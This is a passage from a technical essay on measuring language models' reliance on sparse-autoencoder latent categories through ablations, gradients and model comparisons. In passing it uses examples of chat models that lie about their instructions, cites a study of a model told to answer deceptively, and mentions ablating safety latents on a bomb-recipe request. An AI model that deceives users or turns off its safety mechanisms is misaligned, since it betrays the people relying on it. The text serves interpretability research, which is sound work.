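To see how much this matters, Noël trained six dictionaries on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, starting from the same random weights so that a latent in one should correspond to the latent with the same number in the others. Each differed in one training choice, such as the learning rate, the number of active latents per token or the order of the text.

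On 384 passages, two dictionaries had the same top token for only 13.9 percent of latents. Picking at random among the tokens where each latent was active would have given 3.5 percent. Agreement fell from 18.1 percent with 96 passages to 10 percent with 1,536, because more text meant more candidates for the top token.

Noël also measured each latent's effect at six tokens per dictionary and broke down the variance. In the run with 96 passages, 67.4 percent of the variance was between tokens for the same latent in the same dictionary, compared with 16.9 percent between latents. A simple correction is unlikely to help, since the token's position in the text and how strongly the latent activated on it explained almost none of the variation between tokens.

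Noël then measured all six dictionaries at shared tokens, where the latent was active in every dictionary. For the latents that had such tokens, disagreement between dictionaries about particular latents fell from 7.6 percent of the variance to about zero. In a second model, Gemma-3-1B, it fell from 11.9 to 2.4 percent, or to 6.3 percent with a different rule for choosing the shared tokens.

This doesn't mean that dictionaries generally agree once the token is the same, because dictionaries trained from different seeds often have no matching latent to compare. The shared-token test also left out 45 percent of the latents in one model and 65 percent in the other. Both are Gemma models, and the dictionaries learned from only 12 million tokens. But undertraining doesn't explain the disagreement about tokens, because Noël also found it in dictionaries that Google trained on billions of tokens.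 Even among latents with nearly identical decoder directions, the top token matched for at most about 60 percent.

For a category ablation, the analyst can avoid the problem by choosing where to measure based on the inputs. The analyst can ablate at every token or at a fixed place, such as the last token of the prompt, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* does.

The effect of an ablation can also depend on how the prompts are worded. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested GPT-2 Small on sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Ablating a latent for the right name cut that name's lead over the other by 0.89 logits on average. On reworded prompts it cut the lead by 0.42 logits, although the latents were only 10 to 20 percent less active.

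### When another latent can do the same job

In the pancake-recipe example, either French latent might be enough alone. This happens if each has an activation of 1 and the later layers respond to at most one unit of their combined push toward French. The probability of a French reply is then

$$m = 0.3 + 0.6 \times \min(1,\; a_1 + a_2)$$

With both latents active, the probability is 90 percent. Ablating either one alone doesn't change it, because the sum is still 1, but ablating both lowers it to 30 percent, a drop of 60 percentage points.

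Cho and colleagues looked for this kind of redundancy among latents that respond to a single word. After ablating such a latent, they converted the remaining activation into a ranking of possible next words, without running the later layers. They counted the latent's word as recovered if its average rank was no more than twice its average rank before the ablation, with some leeway for words near the top.

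| Dictionary family | Language model | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaScope | Llama-3.1-8B | 98% |
| LlamaScope | DeepSeek-R1-8B | 96% |
| GemmaScope | Gemma-2-2B | 71% |
| GemmaScope | Gemma-2-9B | 62% |
| GemmaScope | Gemma-3-1B | 91% |
| BatchTopK | Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B | 68% |
| An older family, one layer only | GPT-2 Small | 27% |

"Recovered" is slightly misleading, because the test doesn't let any other latent become more active. A high rate means that the rest of the activation already pointed to the word, or that the latent had contributed little. The ablation can still have an effect. In 31 of Llama's 32 layers, ablating these latents lowered the word's final score significantly more than ablating control latents did. The gap between LlamaScope and GemmaScope could also come from differences between the language models, since no model in the table has dictionaries from both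 families.

Ablating the whole category at once solves the problem only if the category is complete. If the French example had a third latent with an activation of 1, but the labeller had put it under "European names", ablating the two latents in the category would leave the probability at 90 percent.

Munigety's experiment may show redundancy on a larger scale, but the result has other possible explanations. With fifteen name latents ablated together, GPT-2 still chose the right name on 98 percent of prompts, which Munigety attributes to redundant pathways. The ten most selective of these latents each stood for a different name, so most of the fifteen were probably irrelevant to any given prompt. Accuracy could also miss an effect of the ablation, because the right name started with an average lead of 3.71 logits, which could shrink a good deal before the model chose the wrong one.

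### When latents cancel each other

Single ablations can also overstate reliance, because they can break the cancellation between latents that Delisle and Tan found. The simplest case has two latents that together rebuild a signal of size $a$ along a direction $v$. Each latent's direction is partly along $v$ and partly along a perpendicular direction $u$:

$$d_1 = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u \qquad d_2 = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

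Suppose two latents have decoder directions $\cos\theta\,v + \sin\theta\,u$ and $\cos\theta\,v - \sin\theta\,u$, where $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal unit vectors. If both latents have an activation of $a/(2\cos\theta)$, the $u$ parts cancel and their contributions sum to $a\,v$. Removing both latents changes the model's activation vector by a squared length of $a^2$. Removing only one changes it by $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$, which is about 8.3 times as much when $\theta$ is 80 degrees.

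Ablating the 50 most important latents in GPT-2 one at a time produced increases in prediction loss that added up to 4.8. Simultaneously ablating 455 latents that were partly aligned with the model's dominant direction raised the loss by only 2.4.

Even when the effects of ablating latents one at a time add up to roughly the effect of ablating them together, the damage can have different causes. For the top 50 latents in Qwen-2.5-7B, the separate effects summed to 5.5 and the joint effect was 5.7. But nearly all the damage in the separate ablations came from the parts of the latents outside the dominant direction, while most of the damage in the joint ablation came from losing the dominant direction.

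### When later layers offset the loss

Later layers can also make up for some of what an ablation removes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated, which researchers call self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair for individual attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) across ordinary training text, though it was imperfect and noisy.

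Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some units oppose a signal all the time, whereas the word "repair" suggests a backup that switches on after the damage. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron always responds by subtracting 40 percent of that. The net contribution is 6. Ablating the first neuron removes both the 10 and the −4, so the score falls by 6 rather than 10. This can look like the later neuron compensating for the loss, when it has only stopped subtracting 4.

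To test this, Ahmad and colleagues had four chat models judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons in steps and measured how the contributions of later units changed. For 68 of 81 units, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of those units opposed it. A backup that switches on only after a loss should instead show no change at first and then a jump. The evidence comes from a single task, but it suggests that apparent self-repair can come from units that were already responding to the signal.

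Self-repair biases an ablation as a measure of a neuron's direct contribution, but not as a measure of how much the model relies on that neuron. In the example, the first neuron directly contributes 10, but the model loses only 6 without it, so 6 is the correct measure of reliance.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Ablating every latent in a category still leaves the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ in place, and this error contains more than noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) predicted about half of it with a linear function of the original activation. They suspect that this half includes concepts the dictionary has no latents for yet.

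The other half hardly shrank as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active latents per token stayed the same. For one layer of Gemma-2-9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

$$0.186 + 2.708\, M^{-0.317}$$

where $M$ is the dictionary size. By this formula, going from 16,384 latents to about a million would lower the unexplained share from 31 to 22 percent, and no dictionary of this kind would get below 18.6 percent. Both halves of the error also affect the model. Leaving either one out raised the prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size.

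A dictionary can explain nearly all of the variance and still have a large error. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along one direction. The dictionaries failed to explain 33 percent of the variance in the remaining directions.

The reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ can distort an ablation if the analyst runs the model on the reconstruction without the category, $\hat{h} - \sum_{j \in C} a_j d_j$. Since $\hat{h} = h - \varepsilon$, this removes the error along with the category. Suppose a model scores 90 percent on a test normally, 80 percent when it runs on the full reconstruction, and 76 percent when the category is also removed. Comparing 76 with 90 gives a 14-point drop, but 10 of those points come from removing the error, not the category. Comparing 76 with 80 gives a 4-point drop, but this measures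 the category's effect in a model that is already impaired.

To avoid this, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* adds the error back after removing the latents.

Adding the error $\varepsilon$ back after an ablation restores any information it contains about the category, which can make $R$ too small. To check, an analyst could train a classifier to detect the concept in $\varepsilon$. They could also erase the concept from the whole activation, as Elazar and colleagues did with grammatical properties, and see whether that does much more damage than ablating the latents.

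### What to put in a latent's place

Most ablations set a latent to zero, but researchers also use its average activation or its activation on another input.

Setting a latent to its average, unlike setting it to zero, changes tokens where the latent wasn't active. If a latent has a strength of 10 on 1 percent of tokens and is off otherwise, its average is 0.1. Setting it to that average lowers it by 9.9 on 1 percent of tokens and raises it by 0.1 on the other 99 percent. This hardly matters for one latent, but doing it to a category of 1,000 such latents would add about 1,000 small contributions to every token. Guo and colleagues saw the difference even with single latents. Many latents were never active on the last token of a prompt, so setting them to zero had no effect there, but setting them to their average did.

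An analyst who uses values from other inputs can avoid this by replacing only positive activations, and only with other positive ones. But the ablation then tests whether the latent's strength matters, not whether the latent has to be active at all.

The choice of replacement value in an ablation can greatly change which latents look important. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by ablation effect and checked what share of the top 50 had a match in dictionaries trained with other seeds. In GPT-2, the share was 5.5 percent when they set latents to zero, 4 percent when they set them to the average, and 83 percent when they swapped positive values for other positive values. In Gemma-2-2B, all three methods gave between 86 and 90 percent.

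Ahmad and colleagues offer a way to compare replacement values. Take two prompts that differ only in the property of interest, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If a unit's activation is $a$ on the first prompt and $a'$ on the second, with midpoint $m$, then replacing $a$ with a value $v$ is a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation as it was, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the value from the other prompt. If a neuron has activations of 9 and 5 on the two prompts, setting it to zero is a dose of −3.5, far beyond anything either prompt produces. For a latent with activations of 9 and 0, setting it to zero is a dose of −1. Zero is therefore a natural value for a latent that is usually off, but it can be extreme for one that is active on almost every token.

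### States the model doesn't normally reach

Values that are each ordinary can still combine into an activation that the model would never produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with activations that all lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the horizontal position of the circle's rightmost point with the vertical position of its topmost point gives a point 1.41 from the center, outside the circle.

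Removing a whole category could similarly put the model in a state that no ordinary text produces, such as processing a request for a bomb recipe with all its safety latents off. According to Grant and colleagues, this is harmless for many purposes if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it can also trigger computations that the model never uses on normal inputs, and the ablation would then measure those.

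Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect when an intervention works only by activating a pathway that is normally inactive. They added hidden pathways that stayed inactive on all the normal test prompts to four language models, then intervened on the models' activations to change their answers. Some interventions succeeded only because they set off a hidden pathway. On a task about gender pronouns, two common measures of how far an activation is from normal ones identified these interventions less well than guessing would.

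A better test was to keep all later neurons within their normal ranges and check whether the model still gave the new answer. This worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but was less reliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

The problem may be rare in some models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range, but in Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30 percent for one kind of intervention on a grammar task. All these interventions were meant to change one answer into another, so the rates for removing a category of latents could be quite different.

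A model's accuracy can also depend on a latent that the model doesn't use as a signal. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes latents related to brightness in a model that estimates the direction of neutrinos, a type of subatomic particle. Removing these latents changed the error by 11.6 to 14.8 degrees in dictionaries trained with four different seeds, and raising them above their natural values also made the estimates worse. Apparently, accuracy depends on these activations staying near their usual level, and the model doesn't treat higher activations as a sign of more brightness. The removal result alone would have suggested that the model uses brightness to work out direction. An analyst can check for this mistake by strengthening a category as well as removing it.

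### Specifying a category ablation

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether SimPO training made Gemma-2-9b-it rely less on its hallucination latents, as the category shares seemed to suggest. The analyst would need to settle these points in advance and keep them the same for both models:

1. The behavior and inputs, such as how often the model admits that it doesn't know the answer to 500 questions about invented people, each in several wordings.
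2. The rule for choosing latents, which should consider their effect on the output as well as their labels. The analyst then ablates all the chosen latents together.
3. The tokens at which to ablate, for example every token of the question and the answer.
4. The treatment of the error. It should stay in place, and the analyst should test whether it still contains the concept.
5. The replacement value, which could be zero in one run and the latents' activations on similar questions about real people in another.
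6. The sets of matched controls to ablate for comparison.
7. The number of dictionaries to train for each model, with different seeds.

Suppose ablating the latents made the original model admit ignorance much less often than the control ablations did, but had little effect on the SimPO version. SimPO training would then probably have reduced the model's reliance on those latents. If the result changed with the seed or the replacement value, we still wouldn't know whether it had.

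## What should be reported instead of a raw count?

In an invented example, two chat models each lie about their instructions on 40 percent of a set of test prompts. Model A's dictionary has 12 latents labelled as deception, and Model B's has 3. Ablating all of a model's deception latents lowers the rate of lying to 36 percent in Model A and to 12 percent in Model B. Model A relies on its deception latents four times as much as Model B does if reliance is measured by the count, but only a seventh as much if it is measured by the drop in lying, which is 4 percentage points in Model A and 28 in Model B.

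A researcher who makes a claim about reliance should report the effect of the ablation. Some other quantities take less compute to measure or help answer related questions, and they can be useful alongside it if readers know what each one measures.

### The effect of ablating a category

Ablating any set of active latents can do some general damage, so the effect of ablating a category $C$ needs a comparison with matched controls:

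$$R_{net}(C) = R(C) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(C_k)$$

Here $C_1$ to $C_K$ are sets of other latents that match the category's latents in number, activation frequency and strength. The result measures how much the behavior depends on this category in particular.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used controls like these on Llama-3.3-70B, which sometimes corrects itself while researchers are steering it. Ablating 26 latents associated with self-correction lowered the rate of this behavior from 3.8 to 2.8 percent. Ablating matched sets of 26 other latents, with the same prompts and random seeds, gave a rate of 4.2 percent. The effect is therefore 1.4 points when measured against the controls, rather than 1.0. Ablating the control latents changed the rate by 0.4 points, so an effect of this size should also be reported with an uncertainty interval.

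A category can have a large effect on one behavior and little on another. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* shows this with two output modules that read the same activation. One estimates a neutrino's direction, and the other estimates how wrong that direction is likely to be. Removing a family of 194 latents that respond to cleaner signals changed the direction error by 0.02 degrees, while replacing the whole activation with its average changed the predicted direction by about 56 degrees. But removing the same 194 latents roughly doubled the error that the second module predicted. The count is the same for both modules, so it doesn't show which one uses the latents.

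The direction of an effect matters as well as its size. Tiwari and colleagues ablated 16 latents in a model they had told to answer deceptively, and 90 of 800 answers changed. Of those changes, 86 were from "True" to "False", whichever was correct, and the share of correct answers fell from 40 to 33 percent, so the changes were not evidence that the model had become more honest. An analyst should choose a measure that matches the claim, such as the share of correct answers, and state the expected direction in advance.

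The main practical drawback is the amount of computation required. Suppose an analyst tests 30 categories on 500 prompts, with 20 control sets per category. That takes 315,500 runs of the model: 500 with no ablation, and 500 for each of the 30 categories and 600 control sets. Repeating the tests with dictionaries from three seeds takes nearly a million runs. The analyst also has to design a good test of behavior for every category, which may be harder than doing the runs.

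Ablation can also mislead, for example when latents outside the category perform the same function. Because a latent's effect varies so much between tokens, Noël recommends reporting which positions the researchers measured and how many they sampled per latent.

### Activation mass

A much cheaper quantity is the total strength of a category's latents, weighted by the length of their decoder directions:

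$$A(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j \in C} a_j \|d_j\|\right]$$

One alternative to a raw count is the category's activation mass, which measures how much of the model's activation the dictionary attributes to the category, averaged over the tokens of a chosen text. One ordinary run of the model per text is enough to compute it for every category.

Activation mass already improves on a count, because a latent that is almost never active adds almost nothing to it. It also reflects some changes that a count misses. If training doubles the length of a refusal latent's direction in a crosscoder, that latent's mass doubles in the trained model, while the count stays the same.

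Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, used a related score to choose training data. They multiplied each latent's average activation by the length of its decoder direction, then divided by a measure of how much its strength varies when it is active. To test whether latents with high scores matter for learning, they trained models on the 100 examples in which the top latents were strongest. A Qwen model trained this way got a combined score of 20.5 on two evaluations, compared with 18.6 for 100 random examples and 18.9 for the full dataset. Two other ways of choosing 100 examples did better, at 21.7 and 22.6.

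So the score seems somewhat informative. But out of about 65,000 latents, the same four ranked highest for two different datasets, which suggests that the score favors latents that are strong on almost any text.

Activation mass is a reasonable way to describe how prominent a category is in a given text, but it can't replace an ablation because it leaves out how sensitive the model's output is to each latent. Two categories with equal mass can have very different effects on the output.

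### Estimating the effect from gradients

Gradients bring the output back in without a separate ablation for every latent. The gradient $\nabla m$ describes how fast the behavior measure $m$ changes as the activation moves in each direction. Multiplying it by what each latent contributes gives an estimate of how far $m$ would fall without the category:

$$\hat{R}(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j \in C}\sum_t a_{j,t}\; d_j \cdot \nabla_{h_t} m\right]$$

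where $t$ runs over the tokens of a prompt. One backward pass per prompt, a calculation that works back from the output through the layers, gives estimates for every latent in the dictionary. For the 30 categories and their controls, that means 500 forward and 500 backward passes instead of 315,500 runs.

The behavior measure has to vary smoothly for this to work. Whether the model lied is a yes-or-no measure with no useful gradient, so the analyst needs a substitute, such as the difference in log-probability between a true and a false answer. The estimate is relevant to lying only to the extent that the substitute measures lying.

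The gradient usually predicts the direction of a single latent's effect correctly, as Guo and colleagues found in four models. They also used it to choose up to ten latents per task, then ablated each set on new prompts. In every combination of model and task, ablating these sets had a larger average effect than ablating sets chosen by the correlation between the latents' activations and the output. The estimate is less accurate for large interventions. When they steered with a latent at five times its maximum activation, the estimate was off by more than half in most cases.

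Multiplying the gradient by the activation matters. Tiwari and colleagues also ranked latents by the gradient alone, and ablating the top 16 changed only 5.4 percent of answers, less than a third as many as ablating their best set of 16. They suggest this is partly because some latents with large gradients are hardly active, so ablating them removes little.

A gradient can also miss a large effect completely, because it measures only the effect of small changes from the model's current state. In the earlier example with two French latents, the probability of a French reply falls only when their activations add up to less than 1, by 0.6 for each unit below that. With both activations at 1, both gradients are zero, so the estimate for the category is zero, although ablating both latents lowers the probability by 60 percentage points.

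A method called integrated gradients can fix this by shrinking the latents to zero in steps and averaging the gradient along the way. If both French latents shrink together, the gradient is zero for the first half of the path and 0.6 for the second half, an average of 0.3. Each latent gets credit for 30 points, and the total is the correct 60. This takes perhaps ten times as many passes as a single gradient, but far fewer than ablating each latent separately.

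Even so, these are estimates of an ablation's effect. A sensible procedure is to use them to screen all the categories, then ablate the categories that a conclusion will depend on, along with a few that seemed unimportant.

### How many latents carry the effect?

Researchers can rank the latents, ablate the top one, then the top two together, and so on, and plot the effect against the number removed. The curve shows whether one latent produces nearly all of the effect or many share it, which a single number for the whole category doesn't show. If a few latents produce most of the effect, the curve rises steeply and then flattens. It can also fall, as it did when Tiwari and colleagues went from 96 latents to 126. This can happen if the later latents push the output the other way.

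The effective number of latents summarizes the same thing in one figure. If $r_j$ is the effect of ablating latent $j$ alone, then

$$N_{eff} = \frac{\left(\sum_j |r_j|\right)^2}{\sum_j r_j^2}$$

If ten latents have equal effects, $N_{eff}$ is 10. If only one of the ten has any effect, $N_{eff}$ is 1. Suppose Model A has 12 deception latents, one with an effect of 2 points, one with an effect of 1 point and ten with effects of 0.1 points each. Then $N_{eff} = 4^2/5.1$, or about 3.1.

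$N_{eff}$ can't show how much the model relies on the category, because multiplying every effect by 100 doesn't change it. Measurement noise also inflates it. If 100 latents have no effect but each measurement has a normally distributed error, $N_{eff}$ is about 64. An analyst should therefore report it only for categories with a clear total effect.

$N_{eff}$ also uses only single ablations, so it ignores interactions. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) also tests combinations. For each prompt, it keeps or removes different subsets of the most active latents and measures the behavior each time. This shows how much of the behavior single latents can explain and how much depends on combinations. For the French latents above, single ablations explain none of the effect and the pair explains all of it. The number of subsets doubles with each added latent,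 reaching 4,096 for 12 latents, so the method estimates its results from a sample.

### Following the same latents between checkpoints

Researchers can find out what training changed by measuring the same latents' effects in both versions of a model. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, did this for three small language models at several checkpoints (points in their original training). To study how the models learn subject-verb agreement, they trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents each on two or three checkpoints at a time.

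Their measure starts with the indirect effect of a latent, meaning how much ablating it hurts the right answer:

$$IE_j = m'(x \mid a_j = 0) - m'(x), \qquad m'(x) = \log p(\text{wrong} \mid x) - \log p(\text{correct} \mid x)$$

A positive value means that the latent was helping. They estimated these effects with integrated gradients and compared two checkpoints, $c_1$ and $c_2$, by taking a ratio:

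$$RelIE_j = \frac{|IE_j^{c_2}|}{|IE_j^{c_1}| + |IE_j^{c_2}|}$$

A value near 0 means the latent matters mostly at the earlier checkpoint, 0.5 means it matters equally at both, and a value near 1 means it matters mostly at the later one.

In Pythia-1B, accuracy hardly changed between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training, but the set of latents with the largest effects changed a good deal. Many latents mattered at both checkpoints, while others mattered almost entirely at one. Some latents for particular word endings became less important, and latents for broader classes, such as prepositions, became more important.

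To check the ratio, Bayazit and colleagues ablated the ten most important latents for each task one at a time and compared the damage at the two checkpoints. The rank correlation between this comparison and $RelIE$ averaged 0.945 for Pythia and 0.952 for a second model, OLMo. For a measure based only on the lengths of the decoder directions, it averaged 0.787 and 0.843. The lengths predicted fairly well which checkpoint used a latent more, and did slightly better than $RelIE$ in one of the six checkpoint comparisons, but $RelIE$, which measures effects, was better overall.

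A ratio leaves out the size and sign of the effects, which matter for a comparison. Effects of 0.2 and 0.8 give the same value as effects of 2 and 8. A latent that helps at one checkpoint and hurts equally at the other gets 0.5, the same value as a latent whose effect didn't change. Bayazit and colleagues also set effects below 0.1 to zero, so a latent with effects of 0.09 and 0.11 would get a value of 1 and appear to matter only at the later checkpoint. Publishing both signed effects beside the ratio would fix these problems.

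The method needs a dictionary that covers both models, which is feasible when the models are related. Training a crosscoder on two checkpoints of these small models took about six hours on one GPU. Boughorbel and colleagues abandoned their direct crosscoder for the two Gemma chat models because it had no clearly model-specific latents. Shared latents are an advantage for this method, though, because an analyst can ablate the same latent in both models and see whether its effect has changed.

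### What changes when the latents split?

A good measure of reliance should stay the same when only the dictionary changes. To test this with the invented example, suppose Model B's three latents have effects of 16, 8 and 4 points, which add up to the 28 points for the whole category. Suppose also that in a larger dictionary, each latent splits into three that are active on different prompts, and each of these has a third of the original's effect. The activation mass is in arbitrary units.

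| Quantity | Model A | Model B | Model B after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of latents | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Mean effect of ablating one latent | 0.33 points | 9.3 points | 3.1 points |
| Effect of ablating the category | 4 points | 28 points | 28 points |
| Gradient estimate for the category | 4 points | 25 points | 25 points |
| Activation mass | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Effective number of latents | 3.1 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
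| Latents needed for half the effect | 1 | 1 | 3 |

As in the base64 example, the count triples and the mean effect falls to a third. The effective number also triples, which reverses the ranking of the two models, so it is no more comparable between dictionaries than the count is. The category's ablation effect and gradient estimate stay the same because both depend on the latents' total contribution, $\sum_{j \in C} a_j d_j$, which the split doesn't change.

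Activation mass stays the same here only because the new latents are never active at the same time. If a latent with an activation of 1 instead splits into two perpendicular latents that are active together, each has an activation of about 0.71, so the mass rises to about 1.41. An analyst can avoid this increase by measuring the length of the latents' combined contribution, $\|\sum_{j \in C} a_j d_j\|$.

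A category ablation still depends on the labels. If the labeller puts one piece of Model B's strongest latent in another category, the measured effect falls from 28 to 22.7 points, even though the model has not changed.

### How to compare two models

The analyst should give both models the same prompts and score their behavior the same way. Using the same prompts before and after an ablation also makes the result more precise. Suppose Model A's rate of lying falls from 40 to 36 percent on 500 prompts. If the two runs used separate samples of prompts, the 95 percent interval for the fall would be about −2 to 10 points, so the ablation might have no effect. If the prompts are the same, and 30 answers change from lies to honest answers while 10 change the other way, the interval is about 1.5 to 6.5 points.

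That interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. To see how much the dictionary matters, the analyst has to train several dictionaries for each model, with different seeds and at two or three sizes, and report the effect for each one. If Model B has the larger effect in every dictionary, the ranking is probably right. If the ranking changes with dictionary size, the analyst should report that there is no consistent ranking.

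In the neutrino study, removing a family of latents for noisier signals lowered the predicted error by nearly the same amount in all four dictionaries, each with a different seed. The best single latent in that family was less reliable, with no counterpart in one dictionary and an effect large enough to count in only one of the other three. The family sizes were also similar across seeds, so some category counts may be fairly stable. But in one dictionary, the family of latents for cleaner signals included a latent that the whole reconstruction depended on. Ablating that family changed the predicted direction by about 10 degrees instead of nearly zero, so the researchers could have reported either result if they had used only one dictionary.

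The dictionaries for the two models should have the same design, size, number of active latents per token and training text. They should also reconstruct the two models' activations about equally well. If one dictionary misses more of its model's activation, an ablation can remove less, and that model will seem to rely less on the category. For related models, a single shared dictionary avoids much of this mismatch. An analyst who reports only model-specific latents should first test them on the other model, for instance with Latent Scaling.

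Such a report can still include counts if it gives the raw numbers next to the percentages. Readers will judge "4 of 112 latents in one model and 1 of 89 in the other" very differently from "a fall of 68.5 percent".

### Comparing what the models write

Often the simplest way to find out whether two models behave differently is to compare their answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested whether SAEs add anything to this. They collected answers from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts and looked for differences in two ways:

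- A language model read each pair of answers and listed the differences. The researchers grouped similar ones, and the language model summarized each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives shorter answers".
- A separate "reader" model with its own SAE processed all the answers. The researchers took the latents whose activation frequency differed most between the two sets of answers, and a language model turned them into hypotheses.

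The language model that had written the hypotheses then judged them on 500 new prompts, without knowing which model each hypothesis was supposed to favor. The differences predicted by the two methods appeared about equally often and pointed to the right model about equally often. The hypotheses from the language model alone tended to be more general. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model alone reported that one "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. A manual check confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7 to 13.9 percent.

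In a model trained on risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice. Only the language-model method detected that the average answer had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

An earlier study was more favorable to SAEs. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found larger differences with the SAE method than with language models alone, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. Kempf and colleagues improved the language-model method and changed parts of the SAE method, which may explain some of the disagreement. They also scored the results differently. If a behavior appears on a fraction $f$ of prompts and the hypothesis names the right model in a fraction $q$ of those, a score like the one in the earlier study is

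$$f \times (2q - 1)$$

A behavior that appears on 10 percent of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55 percent of the time. Kempf and colleagues report the frequency $f$ and the accuracy $q$ separately.

The SAE method in both studies is better than counting latents in a category because it uses one dictionary for both models and counts answers rather than latents. If it still does no better overall than having a language model read the answers, a category count is unlikely to be the best evidence of a behavioral difference. The SAE method could still cost less, particularly for comparing many models, because the reader model has to process each answer only once.

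Comparing answers can reveal only differences that appear in them. Kempf and colleagues included a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is female, and neither method detected this because the assumption rarely showed in the model's answers to those prompts. Models can also behave alike for different reasons. Models A and B both lie on 40 percent of the test prompts, so a comparison of their answers might find no difference. Only the ablation shows that Model B's lying depends much more on the latents labelled deception. A claim about behavior therefore needs a comparison of outputs, and a claim about what produces the behavior also needs an ablation.

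### What counts are still good for

Counts are a good source of hypotheses. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful when researchers don't know in advance which concept they are looking for. They review two large evaluations in which SAEs did no better than simpler methods at detecting a known concept or steering a model toward one. On 113 classification tasks, for example, classifiers trained on latents didn't beat classifiers trained on the model's original activations. SAEs did better at open questions, such as which concepts predict engagement with a news headline.

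An unexpected difference in category counts can serve the same purpose if researchers then test it. Jiang and colleagues relabelled the 200 latents whose frequencies differed most between models, turned them into at most ten hypotheses, and had a language model check each hypothesis against every answer. They found that Grok-4, a model from xAI, clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models, by 20 percentage points. They reported the difference in the checked behavior and used the latents only to form hypotheses.

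Counts are also useful for describing a dictionary. A report can state how many latents the dictionary has, how many ever activate, how many have reliable labels, and which subjects they cover in detail. A dictionary with a single latent for programming will suit different studies than one with separate latents for Java, Python and web pages. Even these counts can be wrong if the published labels are incomplete. The public dictionary that Jiang and colleagues used has 65,536 latents but only 61,521 descriptions, possibly because its developer, Goodfire, removed many of the harmful ones. A count of harmful latents based on those descriptions would probably be too low.

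A count also depends on which layer the dictionary covers. In the final layer of the neutrino model, the researchers found no latent for how deep in the detector an event occurred, but they found a very accurate one in the second layer.

Finally, counting can be informative after researchers select latents by their effects. Bayazit and colleagues used one crosscoder for BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, to find the ten latents with the largest effects on verb agreement in each of six languages. They then counted how many latents each pair of languages shared. Between 55 billion and 341 billion tokens of training, the overlap rose considerably, especially among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, although accuracy stayed about the same. Because the crosscoder and the length of each list were fixed, and every listed latent had an estimated effect on the answer, the rise is evidence that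 the model had come to use more of the same latents across languages.
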